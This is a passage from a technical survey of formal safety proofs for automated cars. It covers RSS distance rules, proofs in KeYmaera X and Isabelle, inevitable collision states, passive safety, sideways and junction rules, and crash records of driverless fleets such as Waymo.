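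The two-car proof takes about 700 lines. Extending it to any number of cars took only about 100 more, which supports the RSS authors' claim that this step is easy. The theorem assumes that every car follows RSS, that sensors are perfect, and that nothing except the chosen acceleration affects a car's motion. For any one pair of cars, however, the leader only has to avoid reversing or braking harder than b_max. Every car must follow RSS because the theorem rules out collisions between any two cars in the lane. *Modelling and Proving Safety in Autonomous Cars Scenarios in HOL-CSP*, a longer report by the same researchers (2021), defines a collision as two different cars coming within a chosen distance of each other, which can be zero if the model treats cars as points.

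They also proved that a less cautious rule, RSS+, is safe. The RSS formula assumes that the follower accelerates at a_max throughout the response time, whereas RSS+ uses the acceleration that the controller is about to choose. With their example parameters, RSS requires 90 metres between two cars travelling at 110 km/h if the response time is one second. RSS+ requires only 69 metres if the follower holds its speed, and 38 if it is already braking at b_min. Braking at that rate leaves the follower's stopping point unchanged, so 38 metres is also the distance that the invariant requires. Under RSS+, the follower can ease off gradually as the gap shrinks, instead of switching from free driving to firm braking. For a computer that responds in 0.03 seconds, the three distances are 40, 39 and 38 metres, so RSS+ saves almost no space.

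Strauss and Mitsch checked the rule for two cars in KeYmaera X, the successor to KeYmaera. Their same-direction theorem allows the leader to do anything except reverse or brake harder than b_max, and they also proved that the distance is minimal. Misprints in the article omit the factor ρ² from one term of the distance formula and make one condition require a moving leader to accelerate sharply whenever the follower comes too close. The accompanying text describes the rule correctly. KeYmaera X checks a model file, not the article, so anyone relying on the theorem should read the file.

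Their other safety theorem covers two cars driving towards each other in the same lane. Its invariant is that if both cars brake at b_min, their stopping points do not cross. At 30 m/s in setting A, each car needs 112.5 metres to stop, so the invariant requires 225 metres between them, while the safe distance is 318 metres. This theorem requires much more of the other driver, because it holds only if that driver brakes at b_min or harder once the distance is unsafe. Unlike the RSS formula, it uses the same braking rate for both cars.

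The program in these theorems allows many different controllers, and any controller that makes only permitted choices is safe too. Strauss and Mitsch prove this for one simple controller and then translate the controller into the programming language Python. They prove by hand that the translation preserves safety, assuming that the computer calculates with exact real numbers, although actual computers round.

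Strauss and Mitsch leave sideways motion open. A car has to stop before it can reverse, but it can drift left and then right without stopping, so the lengthwise proofs do not carry over directly. Crisafulli and colleagues proved a sideways rule in Isabelle for a row of cars next to one another. It was the hardest proof in their paper, with 64 cases. They also obtained a rule for staying in a lane by adding two fixed "cars" as the edges of the road. But this proof covers only sideways motion, and Strauss and Mitsch's covers only lengthwise motion. A theorem about the full RSS rule for wide roads has to handle both together, because the rule combines the lengthwise and sideways distances.

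### Barrier functions

The platoon proof in the first section only had to check that a safety margin does not shrink when it reaches zero. Control engineers call such a margin a barrier function and write it as h. The RSS invariant fits this pattern. Let h be the leader's stopping point minus the follower's. Its rate of change is

v_f (1 + a_f/b_max) − v_r (1 + a_r/b_min)

This rate is never negative as long as the leader brakes no harder than b_max and the follower brakes at b_min or harder. The first term is the same expression as in the platoon example.

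Molnar, Orosz and Ames (2023), in *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control*, apply the method to an automated car that follows a human-driven car and receives data from it by radio. They require the gap D to be at least D₀ + Tv, where v is the follower's speed, D₀ is one metre and T is 1.67 seconds. When the gap equals this minimum and air resistance is negligible, the follower must keep its acceleration at or below (v_L − v)/T, where v_L is the leader's speed.

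They use this condition to find which settings of an existing cruise controller are safe. The controller responds to the distance with strength A and to the speed difference with strength B. In their example, with speeds up to 15 m/s, B = 0.6 is safe for any A that is not negative. If B is 0.3, their theorem guarantees safety only when A is at least 1.9. In a simulated emergency stop with B = 0.3 and A = 0.4, the follower came closer than the rule allows.

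Engineers can add a safety filter instead of changing the settings. The filter calculates the highest acceleration that keeps h from shrinking too quickly, with a stricter limit as h approaches zero. The car then uses the lower of this value and the controller's own choice. In the simulation, the filter kept the unsafe controller within the rule. Engineers can therefore use a barrier function to correct a controller as well as to prove it safe.

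Unlike RSS, the theorem sets no limit on how hard the leader may brake, but the model also sets no limit on the follower's brakes. A follower driving at 15 m/s at the edge of the safe region behind a stationary car must brake at about 9 m/s², more than the 7.84 m/s² that Rizaldi and colleagues estimated for cars from tyre friction. To get a guarantee for real brakes, engineers have to build the follower's limit into h, as the RSS invariant does, and the proof then also needs a limit on the leader's braking. Molnar and colleagues proved their results on paper, without a proof assistant, and illustrated them with simulations.

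The table compares the theorems. All of them also require the controlled vehicle to follow its rule and have the brakes that the model assumes.

| Proof | Number of cars | Kind of road | Tool | What other drivers must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loos and colleagues, basic theorem | Two | One straight lane | KeYmaera | Never reverse or brake harder than b_max |
| Loos and colleagues, extended theorem | Any number, entering and leaving | Any number of straight lanes | By hand, building on the two-car proof | Follow the same rule; enter a lane only where the invariant holds in front and behind |
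| Renshaw and colleagues | Any number, entering and leaving | One straight lane | KeYmaeraD | Follow the same rule, all with equal brakes; enter only where the invariant holds |
| Crisafulli and colleagues, lengthwise | Two, or any fixed number | One straight lane | Isabelle | Follow RSS |
| Crisafulli and colleagues, sideways | Any fixed number, side by side | Sideways motion only | Isabelle | Follow the same sideways rule |
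| Strauss and Mitsch, same direction | Two | One lane | KeYmaera X | Never reverse or brake harder than b_max |
| Strauss and Mitsch, oncoming | Two | One lane, driving towards each other | KeYmaera X | Brake at b_min or harder once the distance is unsafe |
| Molnar and colleagues | Two | One straight lane | By hand | Never reverse; braking has no limit |

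## Can any controller avoid every collision, whatever others do?

Every theorem in the table above assumes some limit on what other drivers do, even if only that they don't reverse. No controller could be proven collision-free without such a limit, because road users who may do anything can force a collision.

### The boxed-in car

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call an action "absolutely safe" if no accident can follow it at any later time. They argue that a driver often has no such action, and illustrate this with a car on a multi-lane road that has other cars in front, behind and on both sides. Written out, the argument has four premises:

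1. A controller sets only its own car's acceleration and steering.
2. On a road with more than two lanes, a car will sometimes have other cars close to it on all four sides.
3. A car in that position cannot get out of the way in time if a neighbour steers into it.
4. If others may do anything, a neighbour may steer into it.

It follows that for every controller that drives on such roads, some behaviour of the others ends in a collision.

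The third premise holds even for a car that reacts instantly. Suppose a neighbouring car directly alongside, one metre away, moves towards the boxed-in car at 1 m/s and reaches it after one second. If the boxed-in car immediately brakes at 8 m/s², it drops back only 4 metres in that second, less than a typical car's length. The neighbour may also brake, and the car behind may be too close to stop.

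A controller cannot escape the second premise by avoiding boxed-in positions, because other cars can drive up alongside at any time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that forbidding the situation "amounts to staying in the parking lot". Even that would not be enough, since another driver can hit a parked car. This is the simplest counterexample to absolute safety, but one could object that the parked car might have driven away in time. That objection does not apply to the boxed-in car, because it has nowhere to go.

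### States with no way out

Once the neighbour starts steering into the boxed-in car and keeps going, the two cars will eventually collide. Fraichard and Asama, in *Inevitable collision states* (2004), use the term "inevitable collision state" for a state from which a vehicle will eventually collide, whatever it does. Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, formally defines a state s as an inevitable collision state if, for every sequence of controls φ the vehicle could apply from then on, there is a time t at which the vehicle is in a collision.

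*The region of inevitable collision* gives the example of a vehicle 2 metres from a wall, driving towards it at 100 km/h. The vehicle has not yet touched the wall, but braking at 8 m/s², it would need 48 metres to stop. The zone in which a collision is inevitable is longer if the obstacle is approaching. If the obstacle keeps coming at speed w, a vehicle travelling at speed v has to stop and then reverse until it is backing away at speed w. This requires an initial gap of (v + w)²/(2b), where b is the rate at which the vehicle can brake and accelerate in reverse. For a vehicle travelling at 30 m/s with b = 8 m/s², the zone is about 56 metres long in front of a stationary obstacle and 100 metres long in front of one approaching at 10 m/s.

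A safety proof must exclude inevitable collision states from the start, as Prebet and colleagues do in their highway model. If the start condition admits even one, the theorem is false for every controller, and no controller can preserve an invariant that admits one. Fraichard points out that a vehicle that stays out of these states always has at least one collision-free path of unlimited length. Checking a fixed number of seconds ahead does not, in general, keep a vehicle out of them, because the vehicle may enter a state where a collision is already unavoidable but comes just after the last second checked.

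Fraichard's definition assumes that the future motion of every obstacle is known. In traffic, whether a collision is inevitable depends on what other road users do next. Suppose a follower that can brake at only 4 m/s² is 50 metres behind a leader that can brake at 8 m/s², and both travel at 30 m/s. If the leader makes an emergency stop now, the follower will hit it. If the leader drives on, they will not collide. A proof has to cover both cases, so its start condition must exclude this state and every other state from which some admissible behaviour by other road users would make a collision unavoidable.

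A proof that allows other road users more freedom has to exclude more states. Each road user has a reachable set, which contains all the positions it could occupy at a given time. A car that can accelerate at up to 8 m/s² in any direction could be 4 metres from where it would otherwise have been after one second, 16 metres after two, and 100 metres after five. In an article for ERCIM News, Fraichard explains that these sets grow until an obstacle could be anywhere and no safe path remains. The start condition would then exclude every state on a shared road, so the theorem would be true but would not apply to any driving.

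Althoff, Althoff and colleagues write in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* that, for a robot moving among people, so many states could be inevitable collision states that avoiding them all would make it stop and wait too often. They instead estimate the probability of a collision and let the robot accept some risk. Fraichard objects that a probability cannot provide a formal guarantee. Under the motto "Better guarantee less than guarantee nothing," he proposes guaranteeing a weaker claim.

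### Weaker guarantees

A weaker guarantee has to specify what it requires of other people, because a good safety record can depend on them without anyone noticing. Fraichard's 2007 paper describes three museum guide robots, Minerva, Rhino and Robox, which chose their speed as if every visitor were standing still. The robots worked among crowds without notable collisions, but Fraichard conjectures that this was only because the visitors kept out of their way.

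The table compares four guarantees that researchers have put in place of absolute safety.

| Guarantee | What other road users must do | Collisions that remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| The car never hits the car ahead | The leader must not reverse or brake harder than b_max | Someone hits the car from behind or from the side |
| The car is at rest if a collision occurs (passive safety) | Stay below a known top speed | Someone hits the car after it has stopped |
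| The car never causes a collision (RSS responsibility) | Nothing | Any collision in which another road user broke the rules |
| No collision occurs | Everyone must follow the rules | None within the model |

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) proves passive safety for robots with minimal assumptions about moving obstacles. The proof still has to assume a limit on the obstacles' speed, because the robot must allow for the distance they can cover while it stops. A car travelling at 10 m/s that responds after one second and brakes at 8 m/s² takes 2.25 seconds and about 16 metres to stop. In that time, a road user with a top speed of 15 m/s can cover about 34 metres, so the car needs about 50 metres of clear space ahead.

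A slow robot in a warehouse can keep such distances, but a car on a motorway cannot. At 30 m/s, the boxed-in car needs 3.75 seconds to stop even if it reacts instantly, and its neighbour can reach it in one second. So passive safety is impossible on a motorway too, unless the model also limits how the neighbours steer. If every moving object were passively safe, there would be no collisions, because every collision involves at least one moving object.

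A passively safe vehicle may stop right in front of someone who cannot stop in time. A truck travelling at 20 m/s that responds after a second and brakes at 5 m/s² needs 60 metres to stop. A car that stops 30 metres in front of it is passively safe, but the truck will hit it. The same 2016 paper therefore also proves "passive friendly" safety, under which the robot accounts for others' ability to brake. This proof must also assume a lower limit on others' braking power and an upper limit on their reaction time.

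Under RSS, a car is responsible for a collision with another car if it failed to make its proper response. At least one of the two must have failed, because RSS includes a theorem that no collision occurs if everyone complies. A car whose controller always complies is never responsible, whatever other drivers do, but it could still be in any number of collisions.

### Free of blame, but not of harm

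The obvious objection is that someone hit by a blameless car is still injured. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian standing at a crossing, facing a red light, while a car approaches on green. In their model, the car "can drive at a normal speed, without worrying about the pedestrian". If the pedestrian steps out when the car is already too close, and the car hits them, the car is not responsible.

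A slower car might have avoided the collision. At 14 m/s (about 50 km/h), a car that responds after a second and brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 26 metres to stop. At half that speed, it needs about 10. If the pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, only the faster car hits them. RSS does not require the lower speed here because the car has priority.

In a second example, a pedestrian runs along a residential street at 10 km/h. If a car enters the pedestrian's path from far enough away and the pedestrian runs into it, the pedestrian is responsible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put this distance at roughly 15 metres, but their parameters yield only about 5.

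RSS permits such outcomes because a car that slowed down for every possible mistake would hardly move. How many mistakes a driver has to foresee is partly a legal question. But under RSS, having priority does not excuse a car from trying to prevent a crash. If the pedestrian steps out while the car can still stop, the car must brake, whatever the colour of the light. Mobileye's *RSS Explained* (2019) likewise requires a car with the right of way to respond to the danger when another driver runs a stop sign.

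### The duty to evade

RSS also has a rule for drivers who are already in the right. If a car can avoid an accident without causing another one, it must do so. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turn this into a procedure:

- The duty applies when a situation is dangerous and the other car has not made its proper response.
- The car predicts the other's motion by assuming that it will keep its present acceleration, both lengthwise and sideways. If the other is slowing down, the prediction is that it will stop and stay stopped. The paper calls this a "naive prediction".
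- The car looks for a manoeuvre of a fixed duration that avoids the predicted motion and ends in a situation that is no longer dangerous.
- The manoeuvre is legal only if it begins within the limits of the proper response towards every other road user. It must also stay within fixed limits on braking, acceleration and sideways movement.
- If a legal manoeuvre exists, the car must carry one out.

Setting A from the earlier sections shows what this can achieve. Both cars travel at 30 m/s, 102.75 metres apart, and the follower expects the leader to brake at no more than 8 m/s². If the leader brakes at 10 m/s² instead, it stops after 45 metres, about 11 metres sooner than the formula allows for. If the follower accelerates for one second and then brakes at its guaranteed 4 m/s², it hits the leader. But the naive prediction is right in this case, and if the follower brakes slightly harder after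 that second, at 4.5 m/s², it stops 3 metres behind the leader.

Steering can also prevent a collision when braking can't. In Mobileye's example, the car ahead suddenly swerves into the next lane and exposes an object on the road. The car behind is too close to the object to stop in time, but it can change lanes too if the next lane is free.

The duty does not guarantee that the car avoids a collision, because it covers only one predicted future, whereas a safety theorem covers every future the model allows. Suppose another car drifts in from the right, and the naive prediction is that it will cross in front if the own vehicle brakes. The own vehicle brakes, but the other driver notices the danger and brakes too. The two cars stay side by side and may still collide, although the own vehicle's manoeuvre followed the rule.

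There may also be no legal manoeuvre. The boxed-in car cannot brake hard enough to let its neighbour pass in front, and cannot steer away without moving into the car on the other side. The duty then requires only the ordinary proper response.

A more cautious prediction would not solve the problem, because if the manoeuvre had to work against everything the other car might do, the reachable sets would again leave no safe path in many situations. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also want to prevent the duty from forcing cars to drive extremely slowly all the time. Their version of the duty preserves the other guarantees, because an evading car must still obey the limits of the proper response. If the manoeuvre succeeds, the situation is no longer dangerous, and the ordinary proof applies again as long as the other driver follows the rules from then on.

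### How often other drivers hit driverless cars

Collisions of this kind are common in the crash records of driverless fleets. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examines the crash reports that companies must file with the US road safety regulator. It counts 736 crashes on public roads between July 2021 and December 2024 with the automation in control. The automated car was the striking vehicle in only 68 of them (9%) and was standing still in 429.

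Most of these crashes were too minor to report to the police. Waymo, the only company with usable mileage figures, had 64 crashes that a reasonable person might have reported, over about 50 million miles without a human driver in this period. Of those 64, the Waymo car was the striking vehicle in 11 and stationary in 28.

Rear-end collisions between two vehicles are the closest match to the distance rule. Waymos ran into the vehicle ahead twice, and other vehicles ran into the back of a Waymo 13 times. Per mile, Waymos hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did and were hit from behind 40% less often. The 40% reduction is uncertain because its margin of error just includes no difference. If the reduction is real, the way a car drives can make others less likely to hit it, though no controller can rule out being hit.

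A newer review, Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, covers more serious crashes. It examined 78 between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Waymo's driverless cars probably covered more than 100 million miles in that time. In 72 of the crashes (92%), someone else ran into the Waymo. In 48 of these, another vehicle hit it from behind. In 12, someone hit a stationary Waymo from another direction, and in the other 12, someone crashed into a moving one.

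Two of the other six crashes did not involve contact with the Waymo, and fault was mixed or unclear in four. In one of those four, the Waymo hit a teenager who had got out while it was moving, and in another it hit a child near a school. The count relies on Waymo's own reports and on some judgement about who hit whom. For example, it includes three cases in which another car turned left across the Waymo's path. One of the 48 rear-end crashes was fatal. A motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as the Waymo pulled into a car park, and the impact threw the rider in front of another car.

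Waymo's figures up to June 2026 show the same pattern over 271 million miles. Its cars had 88 front-to-rear crashes with injuries, about half of all their injury crashes. Human drivers would have had about 169 over the same distance. That is a 48% reduction, compared with 96% for crashes with other vehicles at intersections. The figures do not separate crashes in which a Waymo was hit from those in which it hit someone else, although Waymo's crash reports to the regulator generally describe this. If others hit the Waymo in most of these crashes, as in the 78 crashes above, a smaller reduction is to be expected, because a controller has less influence over such crashes.

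Evidence on other fleets is limited. Understanding AI found five injury crashes involving Zoox vehicles and two involving May Mobility vehicles over the same seven months, but it had little information about either service. Tesla reported no injury crashes after August 2025, and it removes the descriptions from its crash reports.

Counting who struck whom can also miss harm that a driverless car helps cause. In October 2025, a Waymo that was not cleared for motorways entered US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge because of a routing error. It stopped in the right-hand lane, about 30 metres past the entrance ramp. After more than two minutes, an SUV tried to drive around it and collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. The Waymo was at rest and had no contact with either vehicle, so it satisfied passive safety. Waymo's comparison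 with human drivers also omits the crash, because it includes only crashes in which something touches the Waymo.

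## Do the rules still fit together at lane changes, junctions and blind spots?

RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics. Two are not to hit the car ahead and to evade a crash if this causes no other crash. The other three are not to cut in recklessly, to treat right of way as "given, not taken", and to be careful where visibility is limited. These three add sideways movement, crossing paths and hidden road users, and each addition makes it harder to prove that a car can obey all the rules at once and that obeying them is enough to prevent collisions.

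### The sideways distance

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe each car's position by its distance along the lane and its sideways position within it. In these coordinates, a bend becomes a straight lane, and a car that follows the edge of a widening lane counts as not moving sideways. They keep the cars in the right order but distort distances slightly. On a bend with a radius of 50 metres, a car driving 2 metres inside the centre line covers only 48 metres of road for every 50 metres in the coordinates.

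The sideways safe distance comes from an emergency like the lengthwise one. For the response time ρ, both cars accelerate towards each other at the strongest sideways rate that the model allows, a_lat. Both then brake sideways at a guaranteed rate, b_lat, until neither is moving sideways. The distance is safe if a margin μ still separates them. If the cars approach each other at sideways speeds u₁ and u₂ (negative for a car that is moving away), the formula is

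d_side = μ + max(0, s(u₁) + s(u₂)), where s(u) = uρ + ½ a_lat ρ² + (u + a_lat ρ)²/(2 b_lat)

Suppose ρ is 1 s, a_lat is 0.2 m/s², b_lat is 0.8 m/s² and μ is 0.2 metres. A car that moves sideways at 1 m/s covers 1.1 metres while responding and 0.9 metres while braking. Its neighbour, which starts with no sideways speed, may drift 0.125 metres towards it. With the margin μ, the safe distance is about 2.3 metres. If neither car is moving sideways at the start, it is 0.45 metres.

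The margin is there because cars always weave a little. A car can bring its lengthwise speed to zero by stopping, but no moving car can hold its sideways speed at zero. RSS therefore treats a car as having no sideways speed if it returns to its present position before it has strayed μ/2 to either side. Two cars that weave towards each other can together use up μ. Under this definition, whether a car is moving sideways depends on what it does next, so a controller can only estimate it.

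### Which distance became unsafe last?

Two cars can touch only if they overlap both lengthwise and sideways. Cars driving side by side have no lengthwise gap, and cars in a queue have no sideways gap, but both arrangements are normal. Under RSS, a situation is therefore dangerous only when the lengthwise and sideways distances are both unsafe.

To prevent a collision, it is enough to keep one of the two gaps open. RSS picks the one that was safe until last. If the lengthwise distance became unsafe at time t_long and the sideways distance at t_lat, the danger threshold is the later of the two:

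t_b = max(t_long, t_lat)

At that moment, the distance that has just become unsafe still leaves enough room for a response in its own direction. The other distance may already have been far too short for several minutes. If the lengthwise distance became unsafe last, the car behind must brake, or both cars must brake if they are driving towards each other. If the sideways distance became unsafe last, both cars must stop moving sideways towards each other. If both distances became unsafe at the same instant, both responses apply.

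This rule determines which car must react when one cuts in. Suppose the controlled car is driving at 30 m/s and another car at the same speed moves into its lane from the next one. In setting A from the earlier sections, the safe distance along the lane is 102.75 metres.

If the other car is only 30 metres ahead, the lengthwise distance is already unsafe before the car starts to move over. At a sideways speed of 1 m/s, the sideways distance becomes unsafe below 2.3 metres, and the sideways response then applies. The other car must stop moving over. The own vehicle is not moving sideways, so it only has to stay in its lane and need not brake. If the other car keeps moving over, it breaks the rule, and the own vehicle then has a duty to evade.

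If the other car is 110 metres ahead, the lengthwise distance is safe, and the car may complete the lane change. If the other car then slows to 25 m/s, the safe distance rises to about 120 metres. The lengthwise distance is then the last to become unsafe, so the own vehicle has to brake.

RSS needs no separate definition of a reckless cut-in. It also requires more room than the lane-change condition of Loos and colleagues, because it allows time for the driver behind to react.

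The duties of two cars depend on how they reached their current positions and speeds, not only on the positions and speeds themselves. Those current values are enough to show whether a situation is dangerous, as Hasuo requires, but a controller must also store which distance was safe last to determine who must respond.

### One pair at a time

On a busy road, a car may be in a dangerous situation with several others at once. Under RSS, it works out its proper response to each of them separately, as if the two were alone on the road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this a star-shaped calculation because each pair links the car at the center to one of the others. With twenty cars nearby, it makes twenty calculations instead of analyzing every combination of what those cars might do.

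The method works because each lengthwise response sets an upper limit on acceleration. If the response to one car allows acceleration of at most 2 m/s², and the response to another requires braking at 4 m/s² or harder, then braking at 4 m/s² satisfies both. Meeting the strictest upper limit always satisfies the others. The one lower limit, that a leader must not brake harder than b_max, causes no conflict as long as b_min is no larger than b_max.

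This property would no longer hold if a front car also had to speed up a little when someone approached too fast from behind. A car in the middle of a queue might then have to brake at 4 m/s² for the car ahead and accelerate at 0.5 m/s² for the car behind, and it can't do both. To resolve the conflict, the controller would have to consider all the vehicles together, which takes much more computing, and the pairwise proof would no longer apply.

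The sideways rule nearly has the same problem. As worded, it requires the car on the right of a pair to accelerate to the right at b_lat or more until its sideways speed is zero. If that car is already moving right, this makes it move faster. A car between two neighbours could then have to accelerate right because of one and left because of the other. The paper describes the response as sideways braking, and under that reading the conflict disappears, because the car in the middle brings its sideways speed to zero and keeps its sideways position.

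Platzer's *A Complete Axiomatization of Quantified Differential Dynamic Logic for Distributed Hybrid Systems* gives an example in which checking every possible group of four neighbouring cars misses a crash, because the safety argument relies on other cars making room. One car on a road with five cars wants to change lanes. In one group of four, the change is safe because a neighbour will speed up. In an overlapping group, it is safe because a car will slow down while another keeps its speed. But on the full road, neither of the two cars that were supposed to adjust can change speed without hitting a car that one of the groups left out, so the lane change ends in a crash.

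Each group was safe on its own, but the two plans were incompatible. RSS considers even smaller groups, pairs of cars, but it avoids this conflict because a pair's safety never depends on a third car making room, and because cars can carry out the duties from all pairs together. RSS does not allow a car to begin a lane change that needs someone to speed up.

### Junctions and priority

At a junction, cars travel in different directions, so a car approaching from a side road has a very high sideways speed relative to the main road. A driver on the main road who applied the ordinary sideways formula would have to slow down for every car approaching a stop sign. At a fork, a car might have to follow one branch's direction because of one neighbour and the other branch's direction because of another.

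Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore measure each car's motion along its own route and express each duty as braking along or across that route. They also replace the lengthwise safe distance with three tests, in the order shown in the table. The distance is safe if it passes any of them. When it stops being safe, the test it passed just before determines who has to brake.

| Why the distance was safe | Who must brake |
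|---|---|
| Any car without priority could still stop before the other's route | The car without priority |
| One car was nearer the crossing, and the other could stay behind it even in an emergency stop | The car farther away |
| The cars could not be at the same point at the same time | Both, lengthwise and sideways |

Suppose that, in setting A, a car on a side road approaches a main road at 5 m/s. It needs about 12 metres to stop, including the distance it covers in the second when it might still accelerate. While it is farther away than that, a car on the main road can ignore it. Once it is closer, it is no longer guaranteed to stop in time, so it may continue only if it is clearly in front. If the main-road car is travelling at 20 m/s, it must be at least about 80 metres farther from the crossing than the side-road car. The side-road car may then go, and the main-road car must brake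 if necessary, even though it has priority.

Traffic lights only decide which route has priority, so a driver with a green light and enough distance to stop must still brake for a car stuck in the middle of the junction. This is what "right of way is given, not taken" means, and the same principle applies to a pedestrian who steps out on red.

Often a driver cannot tell which way another car will go. RSS then requires a response that is proper for every route the other car might take. In car parks, which have no routes, it uses sets of possible paths. A car with its steering wheel held steady moves roughly in a circle, so RSS assumes that a braking car stays close to its present circle. Two cars are at a safe distance if they could avoid touching either by both braking or by one braking while the other drives on. For a pedestrian standing in a residential street, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues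 assume a delay of half a second and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s². The pedestrian could then move 50 centimetres in any direction, so a car must be able to stop outside a circle of that radius.

The paper says it is "easy to verify" that the inductive proof still holds at junctions, but does not write out the proof. The third test, which compares the times at which each car can "arrive" at a shared point, shows why the proof should be written out. If "arrive" meant only the moment of reaching the point, a car that got there after two seconds and stopped would count as safe from one that got there after four. The test has to include all the time a car might spend at that point.

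### Hidden road users

A car cannot respond to someone it cannot see. If it compensated by assuming that every hidden spot contains a vehicle moving at the worst possible speed, it could never pull out at a blind junction, because a sufficiently fast vehicle might always be approaching behind the building on the corner.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues limit what a driver has to expect, mainly by assuming that a hidden road user moves no faster than a set speed, which depends on the place, the layout and who has priority. In the T-junction above, suppose a building leaves only 60 metres of the main road visible. If hidden cars might be travelling at 20 m/s, that is too little. If the assumed maximum is 15 m/s, the required distance is about 51 metres, and the car may pull out. Until it has seen that much of the road, it should approach slowly enough to be able to stop.

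Every driver must also keep to the assumed speeds near places where others cannot see them. A driver who comes round the corner at 20 m/s when the rules assume 15 creates what the paper calls an "unreasonable situation", which the theorem does not cover.

The rules also limit sideways speed. A car passing a parked bus may assume that nobody behind the bus will pull out quickly, since a driver who does so has not made sure that others can see them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues likewise allow a car to assume that a child behind a parked car will not run out. Drivers can obey such a rule, but for a small child it is a prediction that is sometimes wrong.

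The other assumption concerns the car ahead, which may block the view of an obstacle. Suppose an automated car follows another at 30 m/s, and the car ahead swerves at the last moment to avoid a stopped car. To be always ready for this, the automated car would have to stay far enough back to stop for a stationary object. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put that distance at 45 metres, or 1.5 seconds, assuming braking at 10 m/s², and observe that highway drivers commonly keep much less. Their figure leaves out response time. A one-second response raises the distance to 75 metres, which is more than the 60 metres that the two-second rule gives at this speed.

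RSS instead lets the follower assume that the car ahead is obeying the rules towards whatever is in front of it. A driver who obeyed them would have started braking for the stopped car long before. So if the car ahead is still travelling at 30 m/s, the follower may conclude that nothing is standing in the road just beyond it.

If the conclusion is wrong, the crash can be severe. In setting B, where the response time is half a second and b_min is 6 m/s², a following gap of 40 metres at 30 m/s is safe. If the car ahead swerves and reveals a stopped car 50 metres ahead of the own vehicle, the own vehicle covers 15 metres before it brakes. Braking at b_min, it then hits the stopped car at about 22 m/s. Even if it braked at 10 m/s², it would hit the car at 14 m/s. Only changing lanes could prevent the crash, and there may be a car in the next lane.

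Under RSS, nobody is clearly responsible for this crash. RSS permitted the own vehicle's assumption, and the vehicle responded once it detected the stopped car. The driver who swerved broke the rules with respect to the stopped car but did not hit anything. When road users are hidden, RSS therefore no longer guarantees that at least one of two colliding road users has broken a rule, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge.

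### If everyone complies

The remaining claim is that no collision can occur if all road users follow the proper response rules. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this "Utopia is possible", and their proof has two stages.

The first stage of the proof assumes that everyone can see everyone else and that all lanes on the road share the same shape. It applies the two-car induction to each pair of cars. When a pair reaches the danger threshold, the required response stops the cars from closing in one direction, either along the road or across it. Since they can collide only if they meet in both directions, they stay apart for as long as the danger lasts. The required responses never conflict, so every car can carry out all of its own, and the argument holds for all pairs at once.

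The second stage is meant to show, by induction on the distance between two road users, that cars that cannot see each other behave as if they could. If two road users are 10 centimetres apart, nothing fits between them, so they see each other. For a pair farther apart, the induction hypothesis is that the claim holds for all closer pairs. If the two cannot see each other, then according to the proof a third road user must be in the way. It is closer to each of them than they are to each other, so by the hypothesis it responds properly to both. Neither of the two hidden road users may therefore dismiss the other as "unreasonable", and the rules require them to respond properly to each other. Every road user has some minimum size, say a centimetre, so each step shortens the distance by at least that much, and the number of steps is finite.

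The weak point is the claim that a third road user must be blocking the view. Buildings, hedges and hills can block it too, and the rules can't assign duties to them. The gap may be repairable, because if every hidden driver keeps to the assumed speeds, the others will have allowed for that driver and will respond cautiously enough. But someone would have to prove this, and show that a car can always reach the corner without already being in danger from a vehicle that might be hidden around it.

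When one road user hides another, the argument still does not address the model's limit on how fast the hidden one may move. Suppose a truck has stopped to let a pedestrian cross and hides the pedestrian from a car in the next lane. The truck has behaved properly towards both. Whether the car must slow down depends on how fast the model expects people to step out from behind a truck. A pedestrian who walks faster than that breaks a rule, and the theorem does not cover the outcome.

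The table shows how much of the theorem the RSS paper proves.

| Part | Argument in the paper |
|---|---|
| Following in one lane | Written proof, valid if b_min is no larger than b_max |
| Formula for the sideways distance | Proof omitted as "straightforward" |
| Several lanes of the same shape, everyone visible | Written induction for each pair |
| Junctions and merging routes | Said to be easy to verify |
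| Car parks and other areas without routes | Definitions, with no separate proof |
| Hidden road users | Short induction that considers only other road users as obstacles to the view |

Machine-checked proofs, such as those of Strauss and Mitsch, do not fill these gaps, because each covers only lengthwise or only sideways motion. The theorem is therefore proven for single lanes, but for whole roads it has only a credible proof sketch.

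It also does not cover what drivers should do after someone has broken a rule. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, explain why ordinary logic handles this badly. If "the car stays in its lane" is treated as always true, a car that leaves its lane produces a contradiction, from which anything follows. They instead use a logic of obligations, which ranks actions by how good their outcomes are, whatever the other drivers do. For example, a car behind a slow vehicle ought to stay there if overtaking risks a head-on collision. If it overtakes anyway, it ought to get back into its lane. They translated part of RSS into this logic and derived consequences they consider undesirable, which they take as a sign that the rules need refining.

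### Deriving rules with program logic

Hasuo treats each RSS rule as a condition paired with a response that is safe if the condition holds when the response starts. Each kind of situation needs its own rule and proof, and the number of situations is huge. He argues that the work is still worthwhile because a proven rule stays proven, so the collection can only grow. Deriving the rules by hand would be error-prone, so he and his colleagues have developed a logic for deriving them systematically.

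Hasuo, Eberhart and colleagues (2022), in *Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic*, write statements of the form

{A} α {B} : S

This means that if A is true at the start, the driving program α will finish, B will be true at the end, and S will be true throughout. For a rule about avoiding collisions, A is the RSS condition, α is the proper response and S is the condition that no cars collide. B is new and can express a goal, such as having stopped at a particular place.

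Statements of this kind can be chained. If α leads from A to B, and β leads from B to C, then α followed by β leads from A to C. Hasuo and colleagues use this to divide a long manoeuvre into stages and work backwards from the goal. The condition needed at the start of each stage becomes the goal of the stage before it.

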